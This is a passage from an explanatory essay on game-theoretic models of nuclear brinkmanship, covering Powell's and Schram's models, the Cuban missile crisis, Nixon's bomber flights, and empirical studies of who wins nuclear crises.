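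It is harder to see how a state could become *less* likely to prevail as its resolve increases. Suppose now that only 10 per cent of challengers are determined, and that challengers still put the chance of facing a determined defender at 30 per cent. Hesitant challengers cannot all bluff in equilibrium, because every defender would then resist and the bluffs would fail. Nor can they all refrain, because only determined states would then challenge, every defender would yield, and bluffing would be worthwhile. Instead, they bluff 38.5 per cent of the time. Determined defenders always resist and hesitant ones resist 6 per cent of the time. Defenders therefore resist about 34 per cent of challenges, and a bluff succeeds about 66 per cent of the time.

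Suppose the prize becomes more valuable to hesitant challengers, so that W rises from 1 to 2, and everyone knows it. Their critical risk goes up from 10 to 14 per cent. They still won't take the 15 per cent step, so they will yield if the defender resists, but bluffing has become more tempting. If defenders went on resisting as rarely as before, every hesitant challenger would bluff, and then every defender would do better to resist. The balance returns only when defenders resist about 51 per cent of challenges. A bluff now succeeds 49 per cent of the time instead of 66, so the challenger is less likely to prevail even though its resolve has risen.

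Hesitant defenders now escalate 30 per cent of the time instead of 6 per cent. Powell reported this effect in 1987, finding that some states are more likely to escalate if their adversary has greater resolve. Models based on critical risks alone had suggested the opposite.

Powell also found in the 1988 article that giving a potential challenger a larger stake in the status quo may not make a challenge less likely. In the example, if the status quo becomes worth 0.1 to hesitant challengers instead of 0, defenders resist slightly less often, but the overall frequency of challenges stays at 45 per cent. This is because the rate of bluffing depends on the defender's stakes, since it has to leave hesitant defenders indifferent between resisting and backing down.

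He also found that crises are less likely when the conflict of interest is severe. If winning becomes worth 2 instead of 1 to hesitant defenders, they are more willing to fight, so bluffing has to become rarer and challenges fall from 45 to 28 per cent.

### Which of these results last

Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990) brings this work together and also covers the advantages of striking first, the number of nuclear powers, and limited retaliation, in which a state inflicts some damage and holds back the rest. Schelling called the book the most serious and productive application of formal game theory to deterrence and the outbreak of war. Powell argued that limited retaliation and threats that leave something to chance have the same logic, since both are ways of making force credible when any use of it might escalate to mutual devastation.

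In *Mechanism Design Goes to Nuclear War*, Kenkel and Schram (2024) studied every game in which states compete only by raising or lowering the risk of a nuclear exchange. They call these games contests of nerves, and Nalebuff's and Powell's models are among them. They proved that in all of these games, whether or not the states bluff, a more resolute state takes more risk and expects to do better. This result at first seems to contradict Powell.

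In their example, a defender can reply to a challenge cautiously or boldly. The cautious reply carries a 5 per cent risk of war and secures 40 per cent of the disputed prize if war is avoided, while the bold reply carries a 20 per cent risk and secures 75 per cent. If the whole prize is worth 1 and war means a loss of 2, the cautious reply has the higher expected payoff, 0.28 against 0.20. If war means a loss of only 1, the bold reply has the higher payoff, 0.40 against 0.33.

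The two sets of findings are compatible because they make different comparisons. Kenkel and Schram compare what a state would do and get at different levels of resolve when its rival can't tell which level it has. In the example with bluffing, a determined challenger expects a payoff of about 3.4 and a hesitant one expects 0, as their theorem requires. Powell's paradoxes arise when comparing two different states, or when a change in stakes is public and the rival adjusts to it. A state therefore always benefits from being more resolute than its rival thinks, but may not benefit if the rival sees its resolve increase. Kenkel and Schram note that Powell criticized earlier verbal accounts of resolve, but that their pattern holds in every model with probabilistic escalation in his 1990 book.

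Some of the paradoxes also depend on the form of the model. In his 2003 article Powell treated brinkmanship as an auction in which each state privately bids the highest risk it will accept. If one state is willing to go to 6 per cent and the other to 4, the first wins, but both run a risk of 4 per cent, because the crisis ends when the second backs down. Since the loser runs this risk too, a state that is sure to be outbid won't bid at all.

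A state's best bid is usually far below its resolve. A state with a resolve of 10 per cent would accept a 10 per cent risk of disaster if it were certain to win, but a slightly higher bid makes the rival only slightly more likely to quit first. The state should stop raising its bid when the extra chance of winning is no longer worth the extra danger.

In the auction, a state bids more if it is more resolute or if its rival thinks it is tough, and less if it thinks its rival is tough. The less resolute state can therefore still win because of its reputation. However, greater resolve no longer reduces a state's chance of prevailing, and a state that others believe to be more resolute always expects to do better. The finding about misperception still holds, since the risk of disaster is highest when it is unclear which state is more resolute, and more accurate beliefs can make this either clearer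 or less clear. That makes the misperception finding the most solid of the three, while the idea that resolve can backfire looks more like a result of the order of moves and the bluffing odds in the earlier models.

### Calculating leaders and known risks

No president works out a bluffing rate of 38.5 per cent, but such odds can be read more generously as describing the rival's uncertainty about a leader whose exact stakes it can't observe. That reading is not enough for the stranger results, which require hesitant defenders to move from escalating 6 per cent of the time to 30 per cent. At each figure, these defenders are exactly indifferent between escalating and yielding, so they have no positive reason to change.

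Powell didn't think the model required leaders who enjoy danger, because a state that is very reluctant to raise the risk of disaster may still do so if it is even more reluctant to back down. The model does require states to weigh raising the risk against backing down consistently, under pressure, and to draw the right conclusions from each other's moves.

Kilgour and Zagare (2007), in *Explaining Limited Conflicts*, object to a different assumption, made by both Nalebuff and Powell, that all-out war is the worst outcome for both sides. If some governments would rather fight than yield, a threat to escalate deliberately can be credible without relying on chance. The objection does not apply to a disaster that everyone ranks as the worst outcome.

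Powell was open about what he had left out, mostly for practical reasons. In the 2003 model, states decide only when to stop, not how quickly the danger grows. Letting them control this "would complicate the analytics enormously", he wrote, though he thought it might help to explain why a state that expects to win at one level of fighting would want to limit the risk of escalation. He held the payoffs constant throughout the crisis for the same reason. Even with these simplifications, he could write down the states' bids explicitly only under special assumptions about their beliefs, and he described his numbers as merely suggestive. He later acknowledged that military strength plays virtually no role in standard accounts of brinkmanship, largely by assumption.

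The chance of disaster depends most on the assumption that the players know how dangerous the crisis is. Schelling's climbers don't know where the slope will give way. Players in the formal models don't know when disaster will strike, but they do know the odds. Neutrality depends on this knowledge, because players can offset a danger only if they are aware of it. If both sides in the war of attrition believe that the hazard rate is 1 per cent a day when it is really 5, each yields at 9 per cent a day, as it would in the safer crisis, and the chance of disaster is 5/23, or about 22 per cent. If they instead think the danger is five times greater than it is, the chance falls to about 1 per cent.

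## What the records and studies of nuclear crises show

The Cuban missile crisis is the case that writers on brinkmanship cite most often. Unlike the players in formal models, its leaders did not know the odds of disaster. President Kennedy deliberately took one risky step, and then pilots, ship's captains and local commanders on both sides added dangers that neither leader had ordered.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

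On 16 October Kennedy learned that an American U-2 spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites under construction in Cuba. He kept the discovery secret for six days while a group of advisers known as ExComm argued about the response. The military chiefs wanted a massive air strike. Most of the civilians came to favor a naval blockade, which won a straw vote 11 to 6 on 20 October. Kennedy announced the blockade on television two days later and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles.

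The blockade fits Schelling's description of a shared risk fairly well. Dixit and colleagues describe it as a small step that was unlikely to start a nuclear war at once, but whose consequences Kennedy could not fully control. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, could end the danger by withdrawing the missiles. But the blockade also had the ordinary purpose of keeping more missiles out, and it was less dangerous than the air strike. In the second week Kennedy nearly always favoured the mildest option under discussion.

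Kennedy also tried to soften the blockade. The civilians wanted the Navy to form its ring closer to Cuba to give the Soviets more time to reconsider, but the Navy mostly kept to its standard procedures. It did let a tanker pass without boarding it, and gave the freighter *Marucla* only a cursory inspection. On Friday 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. On Saturday he publicly asked the United States to remove its missiles from Turkey as well. Dixit and colleagues think that the mild blockade had emboldened him, along with an American newspaper column that suggested the same swap.

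Also on that Saturday, a Soviet missile crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba because a local commander read his orders more broadly than Moscow intended. Another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace during the crisis. According to the political scientists Pauly and McDermott, the fighters that took off to meet it carried nuclear-tipped missiles because standard alert procedures called for them.

The most alarming incident involved a Soviet submarine with a nuclear torpedo. In the older account, two of its three senior officers wanted to fire and the third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused. Dixit and colleagues also give a newer version by the historian Serhii Plokhy. The submarine had surfaced at night and was exchanging light signals with an American destroyer when American planes dropped flares to take photographs. The captain thought he was under attack and ordered the crew to make an emergency dive and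 prepare the torpedo. Arkhipov was still outside because a signal officer had got stuck in the conning tower with his searchlight. Arkhipov saw the destroyer signal an apology and told the captain, who cancelled the order.

The submarine's nuclear torpedo made the crisis more dangerous, but it gave Khrushchev no leverage over Kennedy because the Americans did not know it was aboard. The kind of threat Schelling described works only if the opponent notices the danger, and some of the worst dangers of 1962 became known only decades later.

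On Sunday 28 October Khrushchev announced that he would withdraw the missiles. Kennedy had promised not to invade Cuba and had secretly agreed to take the missiles out of Turkey within months. The Soviet leadership had decided on 22 October, before Kennedy's speech, not to let the crisis lead to war. By 25 October it was willing to accept a promise not to invade, but it was still looking for a better deal when the incidents of Saturday 27 October happened.

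Khrushchev's announcement did not quite end the danger, because the American military chiefs still wanted their air strike. Air Force general Curtis LeMay complained, "We lost!" If Khrushchev had believed that Kennedy couldn't restrain them, he would have had little reason to give in.

### How likely war seemed at the time

Estimates of the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis differ by a factor of up to 500. On the day the blockade took effect, Kennedy thought the chance was 20 per cent. A later estimate attributed to him is "between one out of three and even". Ellsberg, who was in one of the working groups below ExComm, and his immediate superiors put it somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

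Ellsberg's group had reasoned that any rational Soviet leader would have to back down without much in return, because the United States had far more nuclear weapons that could reach the other side. Their reasoning may have given a sensible estimate of the chance that somebody would *choose* nuclear war, but it left out the autonomous risk. Ellsberg was astounded that senior people's estimates of the chance of war were so much higher, and later decided that they had been right. He and the other junior analysts had not known how far the leaders were losing control of events, which the leaders themselves discovered very late.

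Nobody can check these numbers, because a single peaceful ending is compatible with all of them. If winning is worth 1 and losing is worth −1, a leader who accepts a 20 per cent risk of disaster in order to win must think disaster at most nine times as bad as losing. At a risk of one in three the limit is five times, and at even odds it is three. So if Kennedy's figures are taken at face value, either he thought losing over Cuba was a substantial fraction as bad as nuclear war or, as his preference for mild options suggests, he was running a greater risk than he would have chosen.

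### The crisis as a thirteen-step game

Dixit and colleagues modelled the Cuban missile crisis as a war of attrition with one step for each day from 16 to 28 October. At each step, each side either concedes or defies. If neither concedes, disaster occurs with a probability *p* that rises each day and reaches 100 per cent on the last, when American invasion plans would have gone into effect. Neither side can change these probabilities, so the only way it can reduce the risk is to concede.

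Both sides know that W = 1 and L = 1, but each knows only its own harm from disaster, C. Each believes the other's C is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. One player in ten therefore has a C below 1, prefers war to losing, and never concedes. For such a player, nuclear war isn't a shared disaster in the sense used so far.

The players who fear disaster most leave first. At each step *n* there is a threshold *C*<sub>*n*</sub>, and any remaining player whose cost of disaster is above it concedes. A player exactly at the threshold is indifferent between conceding today and holding out for one more day. This condition gives

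*C*<sub>*n*−1</sub> − *C*<sub>*n*</sub> = [*p*<sub>*n*</sub>(*C*<sub>*n*</sub>² − *C*<sub>*n*+1</sub>L) − L(*C*<sub>*n*</sub> − *C*<sub>*n*+1</sub>)]/W,

or zero if the right-hand side is negative, in which case nobody concedes that day. The left-hand side is the range of players who drop out at step *n*. Dixit and colleagues guess the final threshold, work backward to the first day, and adjust the guess until the starting value comes out at 10. For example, the thresholds for 27 and 28 October are 1.416 and 1.190, and *p* on the 27th is 0.75. The formula gives a difference of 0.385, so the threshold on the 26th is 1.801.

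| Day in October | Chance of disaster if neither side concedes | Threshold for conceding | Chance of disaster that day, if the crisis lasts that long | Chance of disaster by the end of that day, counted from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1% | 9.9 | 1% | 1% |
| 20 | 6% | 5.9 | 4% | 10% |
| 22 | 10% | 4.3 | 7% | 13% |
| 24 | 20% | 2.9 | 13% | 15% |
| 26 | 50% | 1.8 | 30% | 16% |
| 27 | 75% | 1.4 | 46% | 16% |
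| 28 | 100% | 1.2 | 71% | 16% |

In the model, the chance of disaster is close to even on Saturday the 27th. Dixit and colleagues compare this with the fear of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, that he might have seen his last sunset. But the agreement is weak evidence for the model, because the daily probabilities are guesses that they chose partly to match Kennedy's 20 per cent and the sense of lost control at the end.

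They also report a near 60 per cent chance of disaster over the whole crisis, which is too high for their own inputs. By the end of 21 October, one side has already conceded in about 69 per cent of cases, which leaves at most 31 per cent for disaster. Counting early concessions at every step gives a total of about 16 per cent, as in the last column of the table.

Even this figure depends heavily on how bad disaster might be. The total chance of disaster is about 30 per cent when the upper limit for C is 5 and about 9 per cent when it is 20, although Dixit and colleagues saw no substantial change in their results across that range. The daily probabilities matter less, as Nalebuff's neutrality result suggests.

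The model also makes the real crisis very unlikely, since only about one simulated crisis in 190 lasts until 27 October. This is partly because the first six days weren't really a contest, as Khrushchev did not yet know that the Americans had found the missiles and so had no reason to concede. Dixit and colleagues conclude instead that both sides must have been very hard-line. If the Soviet Union decided to give way on 22 October, its C was about 4.3, which means it regarded nuclear war as only about four times as bad as losing.

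Another explanation seems more plausible. Both governments may have stayed in the crisis because they underestimated the danger until the near-collisions of the last two days.

The players in the model face a rising risk and decide how long to put up with it. Because the probabilities are fixed in advance, the model can't show one leader raising the danger to frighten the other. Dixit and colleagues leave for future work a version in which players have some control over the risk.

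### Whether leaders lose control

The historian Marc Trachtenberg doubted that leaders lose control in the way Schelling's theory needs. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Hymans, Pauly and colleagues, 2023), a published debate among political scientists, summarizes his argument about the outbreak of the First World War. Trachtenberg found little basis for the belief, held by many strategists, that military timetables had overwhelmed the statesmen of July 1914. In his account, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, gave up trying to prevent the war after weeks of exhausting negotiation, which Trachtenberg called an abdication of control rather than a loss of it.

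The point matters for nuclear strategy because, in Trachtenberg's view, the idea that wars can start without anyone deciding on them rested largely on the case of 1914. Other scholars dispute his reading of that case. But something similar can be said about Cuba, where leaders lost control of particular planes, ships and batteries but not of the decision to go to war. When LeMay sent nuclear bombers beyond their usual turning points without Kennedy's knowledge, Khrushchev only protested. Zagare (2014) reviewed game-theoretic explanations of the missile crisis and judged Schelling's inconsistent with the consensus interpretation of events.

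Pauly and McDermott agree that leaders keep the choice of whether to fight a nuclear war. Even if a nuclear weapon goes off by accident, war begins only if someone decides to respond. But they think brinkmanship can still work, because the opponent can't predict how a frightened, angry or humiliated person will decide. They redraw Schelling's slope as a cliff with ledges. A climber who slips lands on a ledge, perhaps hurt, and then has to choose between climbing back up and going further down.

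In their account, risk has three sources. The first is accidents, which are dangerous mainly because of the other two. The second is a leader losing self-control, which includes panicking and misreading a false alarm. The third is other people, such as a commander with authority to use nuclear weapons, or an enemy whose limits a government crosses without realizing it.

Psychological research helps explain why leaders' responses to an incident are hard to predict. Anger makes people more willing to take risks and more confident of winning, while fear makes them more cautious. The same incident could therefore lead one leader to yield and another to escalate. In the formal models, a player's critical risk stays fixed during a crisis, but on this view it may change within an hour.

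Leaders also tend to overestimate how much they control and how united their opponents are, so they may mistake one officer's blunder for a deliberate order. ExComm made the opposite error in the Cuban crisis when it concluded that hard-liners had forced Khrushchev's tougher second letter on him, or even that he was no longer in charge. In fact, the Soviet leadership had discussed and approved both letters.

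Pauly and McDermott use cases to illustrate their theory, not to test it. In the debate, Joshua Rovner suggested that threats of this kind may produce neither leverage nor escalation, and Pauly and McDermott replied that the net effect is still unclear. Janice Gross Stein pointed to the war in Ukraine, where the United States responded to Russian nuclear threats by warning that it would answer a tactical nuclear strike with severe conventional force. The warning made the American reaction easier to predict instead of leaving it to chance.

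Their version answers Trachtenberg's objection, since it doesn't require a war that nobody chooses. But it makes brinkmanship harder to practise, because nobody can set a 5 per cent chance of a leader losing his temper.

### Who wins nuclear crises

Testing whether the side that tolerates more risk usually wins requires comparing many crises. In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Kroenig (2013) assembled data on 52 pairs of opponents in nuclear crises. He found that the state with the nuclear advantage was more likely to win, even after he allowed for conventional military strength and for which states get into crises. He also found some evidence that the stakes matter. In *The Correlates of Nuclear Crisis Outcomes*, a chapter in his 2018 book, he estimates that the state with the nuclear advantage is more than ten times as likely as its opponent to achieve its basic goals.

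Kroenig's explanation is a brinkmanship argument. A state with more weapons could destroy more of the enemy's forces and would therefore suffer less in a war, so it can run a greater risk. In the running example, if superiority cuts C from 19 to 15, the critical risk rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent.

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) found, by contrast, that nuclear states were no more likely than other states to succeed with compellent threats, which are military threats meant to make an opponent do something, such as hand over territory. The study covered more than 200 such threats made between 1918 and 2001. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing what is in dispute and that using them as punishment would damage the user's own interests, although the weapons may still be good for deterrence.

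*The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of their later book, reports on 210 threats. Those made by nuclear states succeeded only 10 times, a rate of 20 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for states without nuclear weapons. Nuclear states did no better against opponents that had no nuclear weapons, succeeding 16 per cent of the time. These rates imply that nuclear states made only about 50 of the threats. At the other states' rate, they would have had 16 successes, so the difference is about six cases.

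The two studies contradict each other less directly than they first appear to. Kroenig asked which of two nuclear opponents prevailed, while Sechser and Fuhrmann asked whether having nuclear weapons helped a state get its demands met. A larger arsenal might help against a nuclear rival even if nuclear weapons rarely help a state take something from a weaker one. The three scholars still saw themselves as disagreeing, and Kroenig criticized Sechser and Fuhrmann's study in an exchange on the political science blog The Duck of Minerva.

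Both results have weaknesses. Higgins reanalysed Kroenig's evidence in *Survivability Not Superiority* and called his finding "extremely unrobust" because it disappeared under other reasonable ways of coding the cases and building the statistical model. In H-Diplo's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, Kyle Beardsley questioned whether some of their findings depend on which state is coded as the challenger. He used the example of Cuba, where the Soviet Union changed the situation by sending missiles but the United States demanded their removal.

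Success rates can also mislead because states choose what to ask for. Suppose a nuclear state demands a province and gets it one time in five, while a state without nuclear weapons demands a village and gets it one time in three. The nuclear state succeeds less often but may have much more bargaining power.

*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats* (Downes and Glaser, 2026) argued that both camps had neglected another kind of selection. If states can see a crisis coming, the badly outmatched ones stay out, and those that remain are about equal in capability and commitment. Arsenal size then can't predict the winner, and the outcome depends on the signals the states send during the crisis. Arsenals should matter more when a threat takes its target by surprise. An earlier draft, *Compelling with the Bomb* (2024), found that nuclear compellence succeeded 30 per cent of the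 time. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (Bell and Macdonald, 2019) had already suggested that nuclear crises work in several different ways, so that findings depend on which cases are studied.

The argument still affects policy. In *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, Ruiz and Preble (2026) cite Kennedy's experience in the missile crisis to argue against those who want the United States to seek nuclear superiority today.

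These studies compare arsenals and outcomes. Their main limitation as evidence about brinkmanship is that they don't measure how much risk each side created, or whether it did so on purpose. *Standoffs*, a chapter of Sechser and Fuhrmann's book, notes that states have rarely made explicit nuclear threats alongside compellent demands. A country with a larger arsenal might win because it raised the danger, because its opponent feared an accidental war, or for some other reason.

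### Risk raised on purpose

Leaders' own papers are better evidence of what they intended. In October 1961, during the Berlin crisis, Kennedy sent instructions to NATO's supreme commander, Lauris Norstad. As Pauly and McDermott report, he listed air operations that would "show the Soviets visibly higher risks of nuclear war" and, beyond those, selective nuclear attacks to demonstrate the will to use such weapons. He acknowledged that the allies would only partly control what followed and might provoke an unrestrained pre-emptive attack. Kennedy was therefore planning for brinkmanship a year before the missile crisis, although these were steps he might order later.

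In October 1969, President Nixon sent eighteen B-52 bombers with thermonuclear weapons towards Soviet airspace, where they turned away and circled. He wanted North Vietnam to negotiate an end to the Vietnam War, and thought its leaders would give in if they believed he was angry and irrational enough to do anything. He called this his madman theory. The flights had little purpose except to alarm, which makes them one of the clearest examples on record of a leader deliberately taking a risk.

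One base used untrained crews to load the bombers, and two of the aircraft flew so close together that a classified Air Force report later called the operation unsafe. But the threat failed. A senior North Vietnamese official later said his government had not believed it, because Nixon was withdrawing American troops and his "big stick" was getting smaller. The Soviet ambassador took the performance as a sign that Nixon was not a strong leader. If the two governments had believed Nixon was mad, they might still have refused his demands, since a madman could attack them even if they complied.

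The blockade of Cuba is a more ambiguous case, because it also kept missiles out and ended in a bargain with concessions on both sides. Fear of war clearly pushed both leaders towards that bargain, and Khrushchev toughened his terms after the blockade began mildly, which suggests that the level of danger affected what he asked for. These cases support the view that leaders sometimes raise a shared risk on purpose and that opponents sometimes respond to it. They give much less support to the idea that a leader can hold the risk at a chosen level, because much of the risk in the Cuban crisis came from subordinates following routine or acting on their own.

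## Models since 2015 in which danger comes from military effort itself

In the models of the 1980s, states compete by raising or tolerating the risk of nuclear war, and it makes no difference whose army is stronger. In real crises, governments usually send troops, ships or weapons that could also win the dispute by ordinary means. Kenkel and Schram give the example of Western arms deliveries to Ukraine, which carry some risk of a wider war, for instance if a Russian general strikes the supply route inside a NATO country. Western governments send the weapons to help Ukraine fight, not to make Russia withdraw for fear of a wider war.

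In these models, the danger is a by-product of military effort, a kind of risk Schelling had already noticed in limited war. They resemble an AI race more closely than the dice or the rocking boat do, because the same effort that helps a side win also creates the danger. A government has to decide how hard to push when pushing harder makes both victory and disaster more likely.

### More power, more risk

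Powell's *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (2015) changed the standard model of brinkmanship to include a trade-off between military power and the risk of nuclear war. A challenger first decides how much military power to use. More power improves its chance of winning if the war stays conventional, but also raises the risk that the war turns nuclear. The defender then decides how far to raise that risk. Schram's *Appendix for "Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance"* (2025) compares the defender's choice to changing the alert level of its nuclear forces during a war.

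According to an abstract for a talk on the model at Columbia University's Saltzman Institute, how much power the challenger uses depends on which side is more resolute. If everyone knows that the challenger is, it adds power until the extra chance of success is no longer worth the extra risk. If everyone knows that the defender is, the challenger holds some power back to keep the crisis stable. As in Powell's earlier models, a brinkmanship crisis arises only if there is doubt about who is more resolute.

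A simplified example with the same stakes as before (W = 1, L = 1, C = 19) shows why a challenger might hold back. The challenger can attack with a limited force or a large one.

| | Limited force | Large force |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger's chance of winning if the war stays conventional | 60% | 80% |
| Risk of nuclear war if the defender adds nothing to it | 0.5% | 1% |
| Highest risk the defender can create | 6% | 12% |
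| Highest risk the challenger will accept before withdrawing | 6.3% | 8.2% |

The figures in the last row are below the usual critical risk of 10 per cent because the challenger may run the risk and still lose the war.

Suppose some defenders are hesitant and never add to the risk, while others are determined and would accept a 12 per cent risk rather than yield. Against a hesitant defender, the large force is better, with an expected payoff of 0.40 compared with 0.10 for the limited one. A determined defender responds to the large force by raising the risk to 12 per cent, which is more than the challenger will accept, so the challenger withdraws and gets −1. The limited force still has an expected payoff of 0.10 against a determined defender, because even a 6 per cent risk wouldn't make the challenger withdraw, so the defender gains nothing by creating it.

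The challenger should send the large force only if it thinks the chance of meeting a determined defender is below about 21 per cent. Similarly, Powell's main result is that the challenger uses less power when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

*Threading the Needle* (2025) uses the trade-off to explain when conventional threats work against nuclear-armed opponents. One condition is that the challenger has a limited option, such as the limited force in the example, that can achieve its military aim without escalating further than it wants.

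### Smaller wars instead of large ones

Strategists have long described a stability-instability paradox, in which two countries that feel safe from nuclear war with each other become more willing to fight smaller wars. Some wanted to prevent this by tying conventional war more closely to nuclear war. According to *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024), they spoke of "coupling" the two and avoided the word "destabilize".

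Powell's model also produces more small wars and fewer large ones, but it does so because a larger war might turn nuclear. In the usual account, wars stay small because both sides are confident that neither will use nuclear weapons. Powell calls a nuclear balance less stable when each addition of force brings more danger. In his model, a less stable balance makes highly violent conflict less likely and lower-level conflict more likely.

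In the example, suppose the defender could raise the risk of a large war to only 8 per cent. The challenger would accept that risk and send the large force against any defender. If the limit then rises to 12 per cent, a challenger who sees an even chance of a determined defender switches to the limited force, and a small war replaces a large one. If the defender could also push the risk of the small war above 6.3 per cent, the same challenger would not attack. The paradox therefore depends on small wars remaining fairly safe while large ones become more dangerous.

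The usual illustration is the Kargil War of 1999, which India and Pakistan fought with some restraint a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. The restraint fits Powell's model, but it doesn't show whether the weapons made the war more likely. Trager notes that the political scientists Kapur and Ganguly debated in 2008 whether the nuclear tests had prompted such conflicts or the conflicts had happened despite them.

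### When overwhelming force is safer

Powell assumed that more force always brings more risk, but Schram argues that a large enough force can reduce the risk by ending the fighting before much goes wrong. A long war gives radar more time to fail and soldiers more time to exceed their orders. It also gives each side more reason to attack the other's command systems, which might make a government fear it is about to lose its ability to retaliate. Wars between evenly matched armies tend to last longest, because neither side has an immediate reason to stop.

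In Schram's model the defender first chooses its conventional forces, which determine *p*, its chance of winning a conventional war. The challenger then decides whether to challenge, and if it does, the defender either yields or fights. Once a war has begun, neither side can leave it. It ends conventionally at a rate of *a*/(*p*(1 − *p*)) and in a nuclear exchange at a rate of *n*, where *a* and *n* are constants. Because *p*(1 − *p*) is largest when *p* is one half, an even war takes longest to reach a conventional end. The chance that a war turns nuclear is

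*n*/(*n* + *a*/(*p*(1 − *p*))).

Suppose *a* and *n* both equal 1 per year, values chosen for easy arithmetic rather than as estimates. A war between evenly matched sides then ends conventionally at a rate of 4 per year and in a nuclear exchange at a rate of 1 per year, so the chance of a nuclear exchange is one in five. If the defender has a 90 per cent chance of winning, the conventional rate rises to 11.1 per year and the chance of a nuclear exchange falls to about 8 per cent.

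| Defender's chance of winning if the war stays conventional | Average length of war | Chance of nuclear war | Defender's expected payoff from fighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 days | 8% | −2.30 |
| 50% | 73 days | 20% | −3.80 |
| 70% | 63 days | 17% | −2.97 |
| 90% | 30 days | 8% | −0.83 |
| 99% | 4 days | 1% | 0.78 |

The payoffs use the stakes used throughout and leave out spending on arms and losses from conventional fighting. Yielding gives −1, so fighting is better for the defender if it has a 90 per cent chance of winning, but not if it has a 70 per cent chance. A very weak defender also faces a low risk of nuclear war, because it loses quickly. Schram finds that a greater nuclear danger can lead a defender who expects to fight to use either more force or less, depending on which makes the war shorter. When the two sides would otherwise be close to equal, other effects can outweigh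 this incentive to shorten the war.

Nalebuff's neutrality of escalation doesn't hold in this model. Doubling the nuclear rate *n* raises the chance that an even war turns nuclear from 20 to 33 per cent. In a war of attrition the players would offset the extra danger by quitting sooner, but here the war goes on until somebody wins or it turns nuclear.

### Danger can weaken the defender too

The risk of nuclear war makes fighting worse for both sides. This strengthens deterrence by discouraging the challenger from attacking, but also weakens it by making the defender less willing to resist.

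With the stakes in the running example, the defender will fight only if its chance of winning a conventional war is at least 78 per cent when *n* is 0.5, or 89 per cent when *n* is 1. A challenger who knows this can make demands of a weaker defender without expecting a fight, so the nuclear danger means the defender has to build up its forces.

Now suppose that both sides care much more about the outcome, so that W and L are 10 and C is still 19. The defender will fight whatever its chances, so its forces only have to be strong enough to deter an attack. For that, the defender needs a 39 per cent chance of winning when *n* is 0.5 but only 30 per cent when *n* is 1, so the greater danger now lets it manage with a smaller army.

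Schram sees West Berlin as a case where both sides had high stakes and nuclear risk made up for weaker Western forces. By contrast, he thinks that using tactical nuclear weapons in Vietnam would have raised the risk of a strategic exchange, and that the United States might have needed even more troops to remain willing to fight.

He also considers a version in which the defender can set the level of nuclear danger without penalty. The defender raises the danger if the challenger still needs discouraging and lowers it if the defender's own willingness to fight is in doubt. A defender with high stakes would therefore practise brinkmanship, while one with the stakes in the running example would make its nuclear forces safer.

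Troops also let a resolute defender prove its resolve more safely, by building a force so expensive that a less resolute defender would not pay for it. The challenger then stays away. In Powell's model, the defender signals by raising the nuclear risk, which harms it only if war breaks out. Less resolute defenders would copy a signal that never led to harm, so resolute defenders must sometimes go to war for the signal to set them apart.

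### Hungary in 1956 and Kashmir in 2019

Schram uses two cases to support the idea that nuclear danger can encourage overwhelming force. In late October 1956, revolutionaries in Budapest overthrew Hungary's pro-Soviet leadership. The Soviet government considered negotiating, then sent 30,000 troops to surround the city and crushed the revolution in about a week. It did so even though it thought the crisis might lead to a confrontation with the West. When Khrushchev's son later asked him why the Americans hadn't intervened, Khrushchev replied that "everything happened so quickly that possibly they simply did not have time".

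In 2019 India abolished the special status of Jammu and Kashmir, the part of disputed Kashmir it controls. It sent at least 40,000 more soldiers and police, cut mobile and internet connections and imposed long curfews. Pakistan's prime minister, Imran Khan, threatened a confrontation but had few options. When members of parliament pressed him to act, he asked whether he should go to war with India.

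Both governments moved fast with large forces, but it is less clear that they did so because they feared nuclear war. Khrushchev's remark concerns American intervention and doesn't mention an accidental nuclear exchange, and Schram concedes that there are many reasons to end a revolution quickly. He also had no access to the Indian government's deliberations. *Verifying Schram's nuclear-deterrence model* (2026), a replication that used an AI agent, points out that India's ruling party had planned the change for years and that the troops were there to prevent unrest among Kashmiris. Since no war between nuclear powers followed, neither case can show that overwhelming force makes such a war shorter or safer.

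In Schram's model, only the defender can build up its forces, and he acknowledges that some results might change if the challenger could too. For example, a greater nuclear danger might lead the challenger to arm less, so the defender could improve its chances of winning without adding any troops.

The model also assumes that a quick war is a safe one. Schram suggests that future work examine cases in which a heavier first strike, or the need to decide quickly, makes escalation more likely. Such cases could reverse the result. If the opening blow of an overwhelming attack carried its own 15 per cent risk of nuclear war, the total risk at *p* = 0.9 would be 22 per cent, slightly more than in an even war without such a blow.

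The replication confirmed Schram's algebra but found that his argument for lopsided forces depends on his formula for how long wars last. The agent, which had seen only the article's abstract and introduction, built a model in which wars end sooner when the two sides use more force in total. In that model, both sides armed more heavily, and neither needed to become much stronger than the other.

### Contests of capabilities

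Kenkel and Schram proved that the side that takes the greater risk is the more resolute one in contests of nerves, which they call brinkmanship in a 2025 conference abstract. An observer might expect the same in the models of Powell and Schram. But it can fail in a broader class of games that Kenkel and Schram also studied, contests of capabilities. In these games a state acts through blockades, airlifts, aid to rebels or limited war. Such measures improve its share of the prize and create a risk of accidental escalation. They also have a direct cost, which depends on how well equipped the state is for a larger war.

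Their example keeps the two replies from the contest of nerves but gives each a cost. The cautious reply carries a 5 per cent risk of war and wins 40 per cent of the prize, while the bold reply carries a 20 per cent risk and wins 75 per cent. The more resolute state, which would suffer less in a full-scale war, also has a lower cost for either reply.

| | Less resolute state | More resolute state |
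|---|---|---|
| Loss if full-scale war breaks out | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cost of the cautious action | 0.45 | 0.10 |
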